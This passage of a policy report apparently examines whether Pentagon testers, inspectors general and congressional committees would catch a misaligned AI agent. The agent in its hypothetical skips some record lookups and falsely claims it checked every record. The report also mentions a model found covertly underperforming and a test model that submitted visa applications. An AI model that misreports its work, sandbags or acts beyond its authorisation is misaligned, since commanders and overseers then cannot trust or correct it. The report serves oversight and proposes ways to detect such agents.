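Testers would probably have passed the agent before the command began using it, because it did the whole job on their sample tasks. To catch the fault, they would have to mix reports with known answers into an ordinary night's work and then read the access log. A new version of the model might prompt them to test again.

The Pentagon's director of operational testing has a legal right to test data, but the logs of everyday work may not count as test data. A program this small is also unlikely to be on the director's oversight list. The new assessment framework would not help much either. Its threshold is 500 users, and the agent has only 12 unless the department counts it as part of a larger system.

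**The inspector general** has the strongest right to see the evidence. The office can demand the summaries and the access log, although the secretary could stop the inquiry because it involves intelligence. Ordinary auditors could do the work without knowing machine learning, since comparing 400 claimed lookups with 360 recorded ones is much like checking a contractor's timesheets against door-entry records.

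An inspector general would need a complaint or a planned audit to start looking. An analyst who had seen only two or three wrong records would struggle to show that the problem was serious. The logs would also have to still exist when auditors asked for them, and an evaluation can begin months after the event.

The auditors might then prove that the summaries were false without learning why. The cause could be a software fault, a badly written instruction or a misaligned model. An engineer might fix a bad instruction in an afternoon, but a misaligned model could be doing the same thing in every program that uses it. To tell these causes apart, someone would have to test the model itself, for instance by checking whether it skips work at random or only on certain kinds of task.

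**The committees** depend on others to notice a problem first. Intelligence agencies must tell the intelligence committees about significant failures, but two wrong records a night would not look like a significant failure. The defense committees could demand the logs if they knew what to ask for. A whistleblower, a leak or an inspector general's report could alert the committees. The incident repository that the Senate committee has proposed could also alert them, if someone had recognized the problem as an incident.

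A false summary could reach Congress, because the Pentagon uses AI to draft some of its reports. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* recounts that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said a tool could draft in five hours what would take staff 200 hours. If the source papers included the agent's summaries, the draft would repeat the agent's false claim that it had checked every record. An official who compared the draft with those papers would find no discrepancy.

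### Would the military notice anyway?

Some military habits should help expose a misaligned system. Testers use red teams, which play the enemy and try to make a system fail. Section 1507 of the same NDAA bars the secretary from eliminating certain red teams without first certifying specified facts to Congress. Intelligence staff are used to comparing sources, and troops complain loudly about equipment that could get them killed. A commander who will answer for a failed mission has a strong reason to ask whether the map is right.

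Nguyen reads NSPM-11 as requiring both speed and safeguards, so a system should pass tests before deployment, be monitored while it runs and be easy to disconnect if it goes wrong. Michael Horowitz, who also favors holding commanders accountable, warns that this works only if the people who enforce the rules respect institutional checks.

These habits work best when a mistake has visible consequences. A wrong launcher position will eventually affect a pilot, but if an agent leaves a warning out of a summary of intercepted messages, the analysts may never learn that the warning existed. Command responsibility gives a commander a reason to look for mistakes, but not an independent log to check.

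Secrecy makes it harder to connect small failures. Two commands might use the same model in separate restricted programs, and each might dismiss its few wrong records as bad luck. The department has a Responsible AI Working Council where its parts can compare such problems, but GAO found that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. Officials from four parts of the department said collaboration could have helped with problems they faced in that period. According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps respondent said that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems.

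*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing of its responsible-AI division, which had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026. GovWin IQ describes a more basic difficulty, which is that federal agencies have trouble deciding how to test complex AI systems before and after they award a contract.

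Dependence on suppliers is partly an advantage, because AI companies study misalignment more closely than any military tester does. OpenAI, for example, discovered that its model was covertly underperforming and published the finding. The government is also trying to learn more from these companies. The NSA has a leading role in a new program for testing their models, and one of its top officials wants access to all of them, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But the program is voluntary, and the official did not name the companies taking part.

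A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force has also ordered the president's science advisers to produce a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability".

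Michael will build the system through which companies report incidents. Their reports could warn the department about a fault before the same model reaches a command. But the company in the air-defense example would have nothing to report, because it can't see the agent's work. Michael also supervises the Pentagon's AI office, so he would both receive the warnings and be responsible for fielding AI quickly.

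The military would therefore probably notice a misaligned system that ignored orders, damaged files or caused a run of failed missions. It is much more likely to miss an agent that skips one check in 10, or to notice incorrect records and treat them as ordinary mistakes. A command could improve its chances of catching such an agent, even without understanding the model's goals, by keeping logs that the agent can't change, comparing a random sample of them with the agent's reports each week, and sometimes adding tasks with known answers. It could start now, without waiting for the framework due in June 2027.
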